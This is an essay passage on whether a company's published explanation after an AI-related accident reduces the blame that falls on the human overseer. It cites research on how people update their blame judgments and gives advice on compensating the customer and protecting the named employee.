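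Nobody seems to have tested whether such a statement reduces blame for an AI's overseer after a real accident, but the nearest evidence is encouraging. In *People systematically update moral judgments of blame* (2019), Andrew Monroe and Bertram Malle reported six experiments in which participants judged a wrongdoer and then learned more about the case. Participants generally adjusted their blame to fit the new information, about as readily when it excused the person as when it made matters worse. Mock jurors were also less likely to side against a radiologist who had missed a bleed when told how often the AI missed such cases.

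However, participants in the experiment with Robyn barely adjusted the responsibility they assigned to match their own ratings of what the driver could do, and those who read about the triage nurse made no allowance for a badly designed system. All of these participants read invented stories. A researcher could answer part of the question by giving readers the same news report with different explanations, including one from the company and one from an independent investigator. Until someone runs that study, a company should publish the explanation because it is true and the company owes it to the overseer, but should not count on it to protect her.

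The lender should compensate the customer before it publishes its statement, so that the customer has less reason to use the admission in court. The statement should leave out the employee's name, but her colleagues will probably know who she is, so she should see it first and have the chance to correct it.
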